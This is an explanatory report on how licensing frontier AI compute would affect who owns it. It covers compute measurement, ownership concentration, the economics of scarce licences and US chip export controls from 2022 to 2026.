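# Who ends up holding frontier AI compute when it requires a licence

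## Frontier compute, and what it means to license it

Frontier compute is computing capacity large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. It consists of specialised chips, often more than a hundred thousand, working together in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Private companies hold most of it. Several laws and proposals would require a licence for some activities involving frontier compute, making those activities unlawful without official permission.

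The usual reasons for such a licence are safety and national security, but it also determines who may take part. Over years or decades, that can change who owns the capacity and who earns money from it. Compute has only a short record on this question, but governments have licensed entry to fisheries, taxi trades and the radio spectrum for decades, and the long-run results are known.

### Chips, operations and megawatts

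A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so researchers measure compute in equivalents of one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, instead of simply counting chips. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

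Operations can also measure the size of a job, such as a training run. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the fraction of that peak they actually reach, and the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips running for 300 days can therefore do as much as 100,000 of the same chips running for 30. The training thresholds in laws on the largest models, for example, count operations, so they apply to what someone does with the chips, whereas a rule that counts chips applies to the equipment itself.

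The third unit, the megawatt, measures electrical power, which matters most to grid operators and planners. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a rule in megawatts has to specify whether it counts the chips' rated power or the whole site's draw.

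As chips improve, computing capacity grows faster in H100-equivalents than in megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI's capacity rising from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold, while growing about 17-fold in H100-equivalents. A limit in megawatts would therefore have allowed nearly twice as much growth in computing as it appeared to. H100-equivalents have a similar weakness, because peak speed is only one aspect of a chip's usefulness. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also published by Epoch AI, reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year in H100-equivalents but 4.6-fold in its ability to run AI agents.

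The choice of unit also affects how countries compare. China holds about 5% of the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI. If an international agreement allocated compute by the megawatt, Chinese firms would get less computing from the same allowance than firms with more efficient chips.

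### Why regulators can control it

Most arguments for regulating AI through its hardware draw on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers at universities, institutes and OpenAI. The paper compares compute with data, algorithms and finished models. Anyone with a dataset or a model can give away a copy at almost no cost and still keep their own, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one company can have at a time.

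The paper develops four properties of compute from this. Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can deny someone chips. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a number and an inspector can check it. And it comes from very few suppliers, so a government can reach thousands of buyers by controlling a few sellers. A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes most of the world's AI compute to Nvidia chips alone.

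Experience since then bears out some of these properties better than others, and exclusion has proved imperfect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, against US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. That is a serious failure at the border, though the total is still small compared with the millions of chips that large American companies own.

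Detection works well for data centre buildings but less well for how the chips inside them are used. Epoch AI estimates, with a 90% range, that Google DeepMind was using about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. A regulator with the power to demand records could narrow it, but would then depend on Google to keep honest records.

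Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, that some dangerous models need little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. They list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. One of the three uses they see for compute governance is allocation, which means influencing which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Any licensing scheme that rejects some applicants does this, whether or not its drafters intended it.

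### Owning, renting and using

A company can own chips, rent them from a cloud provider (a firm that sells access to its computers), or use them for a particular training run. In AI, the owner, the renter and the user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Google owns far more than its laboratory needs and rents much of the rest to others.

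A 2026 deal shows that an AI laboratory can use frontier compute owned by a direct competitor. SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI, owned a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1 with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved a large block of frontier capacity from one laboratory to another without any chips changing owner.

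The law could require a licence at any of these points, and the choice determines who must apply. If it licenses ownership, the big cloud companies apply, while OpenAI needs no licence but depends entirely on firms that have one. If it licenses renting, either the provider or the customer could have to apply. If it licenses training runs, the developer applies, and a cloud company with millions of chips may not need a licence.

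A single rule can fall into more than one of these categories. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule on rented compute that the US Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It regulates the supply of chips, but whether a licence is required depends on the data centre's choice of tenants.

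The owner of a data centre can be hard to identify. Some data centres belong to joint ventures or to companies set up for a single project, with outside investors holding part of the equity. Epoch AI informally assigns such sites to the technology company behind them. A licensing law would need a stricter rule, because its choice of legal owner would decide who held the licence if the partners fell out or sold their stakes.

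### Who holds AI compute now

The published ownership figures cover all leading AI chips, so they measure frontier compute only roughly. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership therefore became more concentrated even though there was no general licence to hold compute. Anyone who later attributes concentration to a licence will have to show a change from that trend.

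The Herfindahl index (HHI) measures concentration as the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders. It ranges from close to zero, for a market with a great many small holders, to 10,000 for a market with only one. Squaring gives large holders extra weight, so one firm with 20% adds 400 points, while two firms with 10% each add 200 together.

The calculation starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million of these, or 25%. Meta had about 2.3 million, or 11.5%. Subtracting both shares from the five companies' combined 71% leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together.

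Dividing that remainder requires assumptions. In 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta for about 13%. If their total holdings are in the same ratio, Meta's 11.5% share implies 18.6% for Microsoft (11.5 × 21 ÷ 13). That leaves 15.9% for Amazon and Oracle, which the table splits evenly. SpaceX's two Memphis sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.75%. All other owners, including Chinese companies and smaller cloud firms, share 26.25%. The table treats each as holding 3%, which probably overstates their size.

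| Owner | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 18.6 | 346 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 132 |
| Amazon | 7.95 | 63 |
| Oracle | 7.95 | 63 |
| SpaceX | 2.75 | 8 |
| All others, at 3% each | 26.25 | 79 |
| **HHI** | | **1,316** |

An HHI of about 1,300 is equivalent to a market split equally among seven or eight owners (10,000 ÷ 1,316 = 7.6). Dividing the uncertain shares differently, with no company larger than Google, gives an HHI between about 1,160 and 1,560.

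This index covers owners of compute, and OpenAI barely appears in it. But by Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other laboratory. Google DeepMind used 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

That may not last. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that use could become highly concentrated while ownership hardly changed.

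The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75% in 2025 and the European Union's below 5%.

China's share depends on which chips are counted, as well as on the unit. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026, and a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models.

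### The kinds of permission

Governments could require several kinds of permission for compute, and they differ mainly in what they make scarce.

A standards licence goes to every applicant who meets set conditions, though the cost of meeting them can deter small firms. Under limited entry, the government fixes the number of licences, or the total quantity they allow, so a qualified newcomer may have to wait for a holder to leave or buy that holder out. Scarcity alone can give such a licence a market price.

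A quantity permit is a right to hold or use a stated amount of something, such as chips or computing operations. If the government also fixes the total across all permits, the scheme becomes a form of limited entry. Existing site permits and export licences affect compute indirectly, by regulating the buildings that house it and the sale of chips.

| Kind of permission | What it rations | Who would apply |
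|---|---|---|
| Standards licence | Nothing directly; it excludes those who cannot meet the conditions | AI developers or data-centre operators |
| Limited entry | Places in the industry, or shares of a fixed total | Existing firms first, then newcomers as places come free |
| Quantity permit | Amounts of chips, operations or power | Chip owners, or developers planning a training run |
| Site permit | Suitable locations and, often, grid power | The company building the data centre, which may not be an AI company |
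| Export licence | Foreign buyers' access to chips | The exporter, although a refusal falls on the buyer too |

As of December 2026, no country is known to require a general licence to hold frontier compute. A company that can lawfully buy the chips and has a site with power may generally run as many as it likes.

A distributional effect here means a change in who holds capacity and who receives the income from it. It is separate from any effect on the total amount of compute, and may currently be larger. Europe 2031 observes that chip makers are already producing at close to their maximum regardless of where the chips go, so a chip denied to one buyer will usually go to another. Capacity and income can also go to different parties. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained the use of the chips and SpaceX received the rent. A licence holder who leases out the licensed capacity would likewise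 earn income from the licence while someone else uses the compute.

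## How a limit on entry creates a valuable asset

A licence sells for a high price only when a qualified newcomer cannot get a new one by applying. When entry is limited, fewer firms compete, customers pay more, and each firm earns more than the same money and effort would earn elsewhere. Only a licence holder can earn this extra profit, so other firms will pay to take over the licence. The licence's scarcity value is the amount they pay for access to that extra profit.

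### Pricing a licence

Suppose a licence to run a large data centre brings its holder $10 million a year on top of a normal return on the chips, the building and the staff. Suppose also that investors expect 8% a year from investments of similar risk. This 8% is the discount rate, which converts future money into its value today. Ten million dollars due in a year is worth $9.26 million now (10 ÷ 1.08), and the same sum due in two years is worth $8.57 million. If the payments never end, the whole series adds up to the yearly extra profit divided by the discount rate:

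price = 10 ÷ 0.08 = $125 million

That price covers only the licence; the chips and the building cost extra. The price is lower if the licence will expire or the extra profit is expected to shrink.

| Licence | Calculation | Price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, steady extra profit | 10 ÷ 0.08 | 125 |
| Expires after 20 years | 125 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.08²⁰) | 98 |
| Expires after 10 years | 125 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.08¹⁰) | 67 |
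| Permanent, extra profit shrinks 20% a year | 10 ÷ (0.08 + 0.20) | 36 |
| Permanent, 5% chance of abolition at the end of each year | 10 ÷ (0.08 + 0.05) | 77 |

The extra profit from holding compute could shrink, because as algorithms improve, firms too small to need a licence might compete with licensed ones. Rapidly growing demand for AI would tend to increase it. If buyers expected the extra profit to grow by 4% a year, they would pay $250 million (10 ÷ 0.04). The price depends on what buyers expect, so it can change long before profits do.

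### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that many government schemes meant to help an industry did not seem to make the people in it any better off. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), he explained that the schemes had produced gains at first, but the price of entering the industry had since absorbed them.

In the example, the government gives the first holder a licence for free. The holder can keep it and collect $10 million a year, or sell it for $125 million, and is $125 million better off either way. A buyer who pays the full price collects the same $10 million a year, which is an 8% return, the same as on other investments of similar risk. Customers still pay the higher prices, but the firm now serving them makes no unusual profit.

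If the government then abolishes the limit, the licence becomes worthless. The buyer loses $125 million, while a first holder who has already sold loses nothing. A buyer who borrowed $100 million of the price still owes that money but no longer has the income that was going to repay it. According to *No transitional gains traps?* (2012), a blog post about Canadian dairy quotas, some holders could go bankrupt this way because they and their banks had counted on the extra profit continuing. *The transitional gains trap* (Carden and Moore, 2025) uses Tullock's theory to explain why holders fight to keep a privilege that earns them only a competitive return.

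The problem grows over years, as licences pass from their first holders to buyers. If 5% of licences change hands each year, each equally likely to be sold, first holders still have 77% of them after five years, 49% after 14 years and 21% after 30. Abolishing the scheme after five years would mostly take back value that holders had been given for free, but after 30 years it would mostly destroy value that holders had paid for. An early review would therefore find little sign of the problem, even though ending the scheme then would do the least harm.

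Alaska's oil revenue shows that who gains from a right depends heavily on whether people can sell it. The state considered paying the revenue to residents in cash. Tullock (1986) pointed out in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* that any American may move to Alaska, so newcomers would have kept arriving until smaller payments per person had removed most of the advantage of living there. He suggested giving each existing resident a transferable certificate for a fixed share of future royalties. Those residents could then have captured the whole future gain, because anyone who came later would have had to buy a certificate. A permanent, tradable licence likewise lets its first holders capture the whole future gain.

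Later buyers earn a normal return only if they forecast correctly. If the extra profit unexpectedly doubled, the licence's price would rise from $125 million to $250 million, and whoever held it at the time would gain $125 million. Forecasts about AI have often been badly wrong, so later buyers of a compute licence could also make large gains or losses.

The economist Donald Wittman has objected to the idea of the trap, arguing that if a scheme wastes money overall, the people who would gain from ending it could compensate the holders and still come out ahead. *No transitional gains traps?* describes how Canada could do this for milk by abolishing the quotas and import tariffs, borrowing to buy out the farmers, and repaying the debt with a tax on dairy products. Even with the tax, milk would cost slightly less than before. But voters notice a new tax more readily than a price that has always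 been too high, and the government cannot easily guarantee that farmers will not ask for more help later. Munger (2018) argues in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* that holders also have little reason to trust a promise of compensation.

A government can also give notice before it voids a licence. Adam Smith recommended removing trade protection slowly and "after a very long warning", as AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023) recounts. If the government announced that the example licence would become void in 10 years, the licence's price would fall at once from $125 million to $67 million, a loss of $58 million. With 20 years' notice, the loss would be $27 million, but customers would pay the higher prices for those 20 years, and holders could use the time to lobby for a reversal.

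Tullock advised against creating such schemes in the first place. That may be hard, because a limit on numbers can grow out of a rule with a different purpose. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, accepts that there are good reasons to regulate taxis but warns that rules protecting vulnerable customers always attract pressure to extend them. A safety standard for compute could turn into a limit on entry in the same way.

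### Whether the first allocation matters

If holders can trade licences freely, the first allocation may seem to affect who gets rich but not who ends up holding the licences. Suppose a licence would earn firm A $12 million a year in extra profit and firm B only $10 million. At a discount rate of 8%, the licence is worth $150 million to A and $125 million to B. If A receives it, A keeps it, because B will not offer enough. If B receives it, A buys it for between $125 million and $150 million.

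This conclusion holds only if trading costs little and firms know roughly what a licence is worth. No firm can be large enough to move the price by itself, and every firm must be able to raise as much money as the licence is worth to it. The value of a licence to one firm must also not depend on which other firm would otherwise get it. Most of these conditions would be hard to meet for frontier compute.

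In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, Hahn (1984) examined what happens when one firm is large enough to move the price. His model concerns pollution permits, but it applies to anything firms trade whose total supply is fixed. The small firms take the price as given and buy until one more permit is worth what it costs. The large firm knows that buying more raises the price it pays for every permit it buys, and that selling more lowers the price it receives.

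A small example reproduces the result. Suppose the government caps compute at 100 units. The first unit is worth $100 to the large firm, the second $99, and so on down, and the small firms as a group value their units in the same way. The most valuable division is 50 units each, at a price of $50. Let Q be the number of units the large firm ends up with and A the number it received free. The small firms hold the other 100 − Q units, so one more is worth $Q to them, and that sets the price. For the large firm, the full cost of one more unit is the price, Q, plus the increase it causes on the Q − A units it is buying. It stops when this equals the value of one more unit:

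100 − Q = Q + (Q − A), so Q = (100 + A) ÷ 3

| Units the large firm receives free | Units it ends up with | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | $33 |
| 50 | 50 | $50 |
| 100 | 67 | $67 |

If the large firm receives no free units, it limits its purchases to keep the price down, and if it receives all 100, it limits its sales to keep the price up. For every three extra units it receives at the start, it has one extra at the end, so trading corrects only part of an uneven allocation. In this example, the total value of the compute falls by about 4% at either extreme, while the shift in who holds it is much larger.

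In Hahn's model, a firm's power over the price depends on how much it wants to buy or sell, not on its size alone, so a large firm that receives exactly the permits it needs has no influence. A regulator could in principle choose that allocation. But Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, observes that regulators rarely know enough about firms' costs to do so, and that politics would stop them from making the constant adjustments needed.

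Because a few companies own most AI compute, a market in compute permits might have several large traders rather than many small ones. Montero describes Malueg and Yates's model of such markets, in which buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they would accept, so too few permits change hands and more of the first allocation survives. Montero is not fully satisfied with the model, because a slightly more flexible version would probably allow many outcomes, including the competitive one. Theory therefore gives good reason to expect a first allocation among a few large firms to last, but it doesn't show how much of it would.

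Unequal access to credit can have the same effect, even without market power. Suppose firm A is a newcomer that can borrow only $60 million. If A receives the licence free, it keeps it, because the licence is worth $150 million to A and B will offer at most $125 million. If B receives the licence, A cannot borrow enough to buy it, so B keeps it despite being the less profitable user. If A faced a higher interest rate than B, say 12%, its $12 million a year would be worth only $100 million, and it would sell to B even after receiving the licence free. These disadvantages grow as the licence price rises, so newcomers who could afford to enter an industry in its first year may be unable to 20 years later.

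### Why an incumbent may outbid a newcomer

The remaining premise is that a licence's value to one firm does not depend on who else might get it. This is false whenever the bidders are rivals. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published the classic argument for patents in 1982, and it applies equally to licences.

Suppose one firm has the only licence in a market and earns profits with a present value of 100. The government offers a second licence. If a newcomer gets it, the two firms will compete and earn 35 each, so the newcomer will pay up to 35. The incumbent will earn 100 if it buys the second licence and 35 if it does not, so it will pay up to 65. It can win by bidding just over 35, and it never has to use the licence.

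The incumbent can outbid a newcomer for a licence because a monopoly can charge customers more. A monopoly might earn 100, for example, while two competing firms earn 70 between them. The incumbent outbids the newcomer whenever the monopoly profit is larger than the two competitors' combined profit, which can be true even if the incumbent is less efficient. If a less efficient incumbent would earn 80 alone, or 20 beside a newcomer earning 45, it will pay up to 60 for the licence, while the newcomer will pay only up to 45. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, describes the central thesis of Gilbert and Newbery's paper as the claim that an inefficient monopolist has reason to outspend more efficient rivals.

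The argument fails if the two firms would serve different customers or expand the market. If each would earn 55, the incumbent will pay only 45 to keep the newcomer out, and the newcomer, which will pay up to 55, outbids it. The argument also fails if rivals can enter without a licence. An incumbent that bought every licence to own frontier compute would gain little protection if its rivals could rent chips abroad.

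When there are several incumbents, each may wait for another to buy the licence that would let a newcomer in. Suppose two firms earn 35 each and a third would reduce everyone to 20. Keeping it out is worth 15 to each incumbent, or 30 together, while the newcomer would pay at most 20 for the licence. But neither incumbent gains by paying 20 on its own, so the newcomer may get in. Rodriguez (1997) studied licences sold one after another and found that when several firms already have them, newcomers buy licences at every stage. With one incumbent or none, a single firm may shut everyone else out or entry may occur at every stage, depending on the numbers.

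*License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2006) showed that selling more licences need not make the market more competitive, because it also changes how the incumbents free-ride on one another. Yoo modelled auctions with one leading incumbent and many smaller ones, and found that limiting the leader's participation may or may not make entry more likely.

Time can also work against the incumbent, because it has to keep buying licences if the government keeps releasing them. Outbidding three newcomers willing to pay 35 each would cost it 105, more than the entire monopoly profit. Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, showed that the usual argument that a monopoly will last can fail when capacity arrives in many instalments, because keeping a rival out now changes the cost of doing so later. In some cases the incumbent blocks entry only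 at the last stage. But a sequence of sales can also create a monopoly. Krishna (1999), in *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, found that one of two initially equal bidders will end up with all the capacity if, in the final stage, each additional unit is worth more than the one before.

Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the firm willing to spend the most is certain to win. That fits an auction reasonably well, but not a research race, where a rival can get lucky. For compute licences, the number of incumbents probably matters more than this assumption. Frontier AI has several, which weakens the argument today, but a licensing scheme that reduced them to one or two would strengthen it.

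### Who gains at the start

A government can give out the first licences in four main ways, which differ in who receives the $125 million that the example licence is worth on its first day.

| Method | Who receives the value | How firms compete for it |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Firms already active | By building up past use before the cut-off date |
| Auction | The government, if enough firms bid | By offering money |
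| Lottery | The winners, including people who only want to resell | By submitting applications |
| Merit selection | The chosen firms, minus what they spent on winning | By preparing plans and lobbying officials |

Grandfathering is the easiest method to agree on, since it benefits the firms most able to block a scheme. But if firms expect compute permits to depend on how many chips they own, they have a reason to buy chips early. Basing permits on holdings at an earlier date prevents this, provided the records exist. Hahn's thesis notes that allocating pollution permits by recent emissions would unfairly punish firms that had cleaned up early. A developer that had voluntarily held back a large training run could lose out in the same way.

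An auction gives the first licence holders no windfall. They pay the full price and earn a normal return, so they are in Tullock's trap from the first day. Abolishing the limit a year later would hurt them as much as abolishing it after decades would hurt buyers under the other methods. But when few firms bid, the government receives less and the winners keep part of the gain. In the Gilbert and Newbery example, the incumbent pays just over 35 for something worth 65 to it.

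A lottery attracts people who want a licence only to resell it. With 10 licences worth $125 million each and 1,000 applicants, each application has an expected value of $1.25 million. If applying costs $100,000, it is worth entering until there are 12,500 applicants, when their combined costs equal the total value of the licences. Firms that want to operate but did not win must then buy licences from the winners.

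Merit selection lets officials choose firms for their safety record or technical plans, which neither an auction nor a lottery does by itself. But if one licence is worth $125 million, five equally good applicants could each reasonably spend up to $25 million trying to win it, and together they would use up its full value before anyone began work. Economists call spending to win or defend a privilege rent-seeking. Munger adds that officials who control valuable permissions can also profit from them, which gives those officials a reason to keep permissions scarce.

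Governments can combine the methods. Hahn suggested giving firms 80% or 90% of the permits they were likely to need and auctioning the rest. Every firm would then be a buyer, and he thought even a firm with 40% of the market would probably have little power over the price. The government would collect some revenue, but existing firms would keep most of the permits' value.

The method may make little difference to a firm that arrives 20 years later. Unless the government has issued more licences by then, the firm has to buy one from an existing holder, for $125 million if the extra profit and the discount rate are unchanged.

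## Export licences for AI chips, 2022 to 2026

US export control is the closest existing system to a licence for frontier compute. Companies in the United States can buy and run advanced chips without permission, but since October 2022 the US government has decided who may have them in many other countries. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to almost every leading AI chip.

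### Who applies and who decides

According to Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' briefings, the exporter applies for the licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. A foreign data centre therefore depends on its supplier to make the case for it. BIS examines the parties to the sale and the risk that the chips will end up in China or help to build advanced military systems. An exporter that sells without a licence faces a civil penalty of about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. The worst cases can bring up to 20 years in prison.

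BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications for each destination. Most applications succeed under a presumption of approval and fail under a presumption of denial, and many sellers facing a presumption of denial do not apply at all. Case-by-case review falls between the two and leaves BIS the most discretion.

A licence covers particular chips going to a particular recipient, who generally needs further permission to send them to another restricted destination. The recipient cannot sell the licence to a rival, so it has no market price. Its scarcity value is instead reflected in, for example, the rent that a data centre with chips can charge customers who cannot buy their own.

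The October 2022 rule was mainly about China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to more than 40 destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes. BIS would presume approval of licence applications for most of the newly covered countries, and denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also required a licence to supply the chips, wherever they were going, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country.

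BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim of the controls as limiting China's ability to modernise its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. These security concerns also help explain why the rules often favour large, well-known operators, since officials can inspect a few large operators more easily than hundreds of small ones.

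### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive unlimited chips within those countries. BIS would deny licences by default for China, the other embargoed countries and Macau. The middle group contained every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and several EU members, such as Poland.

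The rule limited chips in the middle group by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so dividing each limit by 15,832 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

| Route to chips in a middle-group country | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
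|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, if the country gave the US security assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country | 99,800 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
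| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total AI compute in any one country and 25% across the whole group | Depends on the company's size |

The country limit was small by frontier standards. A middle-group country could normally receive up to 49,900 H100s through ordinary licences over three years, about a sixth of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1.

Small orders did not count towards the country limit. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify as small, especially those from universities and medical institutions (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Few of those buyers needed frontier compute, so the exemption protected ordinary research without giving newcomers a way to reach the frontier.

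BIS could approve a chip owner in advance as a validated end user, and the owner's suppliers would then need no licence for each shipment. The owner's purchases would also stop counting towards the country limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and it covered data centres in many countries. National status was also open to companies from the middle group, but it covered one country at a time.

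Both kinds of status required companies to meet a high US government standard for cloud security, pass checks for Chinese ownership or influence, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and report their chips to BIS twice a year. A national applicant normally had to provide a list of its customers, and a company from the middle group also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington. Much of this work costs about the same whether a company has ten thousand chips or a million, so it would have been a bigger burden for small operators.

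### How two companies would have fared

Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had obtained universal status, it could have placed up to 350,000 of them in Poland and up to 1.25 million across the middle group as a whole. As an American company, it would also have had to keep at least half of them, 2.5 million, in the United States.

A Polish company that wanted 10,000 H100s would have needed six years to get them through small orders. Buying them under ordinary licences would have used a fifth of Poland's allowance, and BIS would have refused further applications once other buyers had used the rest. National status would have allowed the company about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, provided it met the conditions and the US and Polish governments reached an arrangement.

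Failing that, the company could have rented chips from Google in Poland. The rule allowed cloud companies to rent out capacity for running AI models, but they would have needed BIS's permission to let a Polish customer train one of the most advanced closed models. A company that might have owned frontier compute would probably have rented it instead, with restrictions on its use.

The percentage limits also favoured American companies that were already large. A US cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have placed only 1,400 in Poland under universal status. If the five largest American owners had all qualified, they could together have placed about a million there, roughly 20 times Poland's basic allowance. But the rule would also have restricted these large companies, which had faced no such percentage limits before. A company that reached 7% in each of three countries would have had only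 4% left for the rest of the middle group.

BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. Two days before the deadline, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) recounts. The earlier licence requirements stayed in force. Because the rule's caps never limited who could own chips, any claim about their long-run effect on ownership is a prediction.

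### Selected buyers in the Gulf

The Trump administration negotiated access with individual governments instead. In May 2025 it reached agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia that allowed large exports of advanced chips to select buyers under strict security and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq. Exporters still needed licences, which could take months to obtain.

In July 2026 the UAE gained much easier access to advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists who may now receive them there without a licence, including UAE government agencies and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, are exempt for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for further approval. Other companies can apply to join the list, but until BIS approves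 them, their suppliers need licences.

The 270-day condition could change who owns G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national-security adviser, controls the company, but officials have indicated that it plans to become American, with mostly American investors, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42 might keep its permission by changing nationality while the chips stay in the same buildings.

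The reasons for the UAE's new status went well beyond the security of its data centres. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. No other Middle Eastern state has the same status, not even Israel or Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

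BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. A group including Tahnoon had agreed in January 2025 to buy 49% of that company for $500 million. Democrats have called this a major conflict of interest, which the White House has denied.

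### Licences for sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The seller must certify that exports will not delay American customers' orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's shipments to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. The plan included a 25% fee for the US government, which would give the public part of the value of a scarce licence.

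Between December and May, companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved about 880,000, according to licensing records released by a congressional committee and reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approved chips would have nearly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which was roughly one million H100-equivalents. The approvals favoured large firms. Tencent, ByteDance, DiDi and Alibaba together account for more than half of the total, based on adding up the figures in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

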